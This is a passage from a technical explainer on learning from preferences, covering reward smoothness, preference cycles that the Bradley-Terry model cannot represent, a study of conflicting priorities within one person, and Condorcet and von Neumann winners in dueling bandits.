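Smoothness is harder to define for prompts because it depends on how we represent them. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 describes each prompt and the reward equals x, which is Lipschitz. If we describe the same prompts by u = x², the reward becomes √u, which has smoothness β = ½. The margin exponent does not change with the representation because it depends only on the gaps and on how often each prompt occurs.

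Models trained on some prompts can predict preferences on others. In an experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, ordinary DPO reached 71.2% accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs, which shows that rewards on different prompts are related, at least when language models assign the scores. But even a precise measurement of how accuracy improves with more data would not determine β, because the benchmark rate N^(−2β/(d+2β)) depends only on the ratio of d to β. For example, a reward with β = 2 in ten dimensions gives the same rate as one with β = 1 in five.

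### Preferences without a reward

Some preferences do not correspond to any reward. For example, a person who judges three explanations X, Y and Z by three criteria, and picks whichever of two explanations is better on more of them, can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No assignment of rewards to the explanations can match all three choices.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
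| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Brevity | Z | X | Y |

This person picks explanation X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Three people who each care about a different criterion produce the same cycle, with every comparison won two to one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three explanations the same reward and predicts ties, even though the winner of each comparison has a preference gap of 1/6 (2/3 − 1/2).

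Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who hold several priorities that may conflict. Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may be unable to decide because two strong priorities conflict. The same person may be unable to choose between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag because no priority applies. If people have to choose anyway, both questions can produce an even split. A winning probability near one half can therefore also result from conflict within a person.

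Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of their model, in which a single score difference sums up all priorities and indecision is only noise. Some priorities concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, which depends on all the rule's decisions together. They show that comparisons of single decisions cannot reveal some priorities of this kind, however many comparisons people make. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn the priorities that comparisons can reveal.

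When there is no reward, a gap can still describe how clearly one action beats the others. If a Condorcet winner exists, its smallest preference gap against any other action measures this, and bounds for dueling bandits use that gap. A cycle such as the one above has no Condorcet winner, but it has a von Neumann winner, which is a rule for choosing actions at random that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every action. A von Neumann winner exists for any set of preference probabilities over finitely many actions, by the minimax theorem for two-player games.

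For example, suppose that X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time and Z beats X 70% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks X with probability 1/7, Y with 2/7 and Z with 4/7. Each probability is proportional to how far the preference between the other two actions is from 50%. A policy that always picks X would lose to Z 70% of the time, whereas this mixture ties with all three. If a fourth action W loses to each of the others 80% of the time, it also loses to the mixture 80% of the time, so it has a gap of 0.3, while X, Y and Z have a gap of zero. A learner can use the gap to rule out W, but not to choose a single best action from the other three.

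Estimation errors also affect the two kinds of winner differently. Suppose every estimated winning probability is off by at most ε. A Condorcet winner that beats every other action with probability above ½ + ε still wins every comparison in the estimates, so the learner picks it and has no regret. In a cycle, the learner's estimated mixture wins at least ½ − ε of its comparisons against any opponent, but even small errors usually change the mixture slightly. The learner's regret then falls only in proportion to the error, even if every preference in the cycle is clear.
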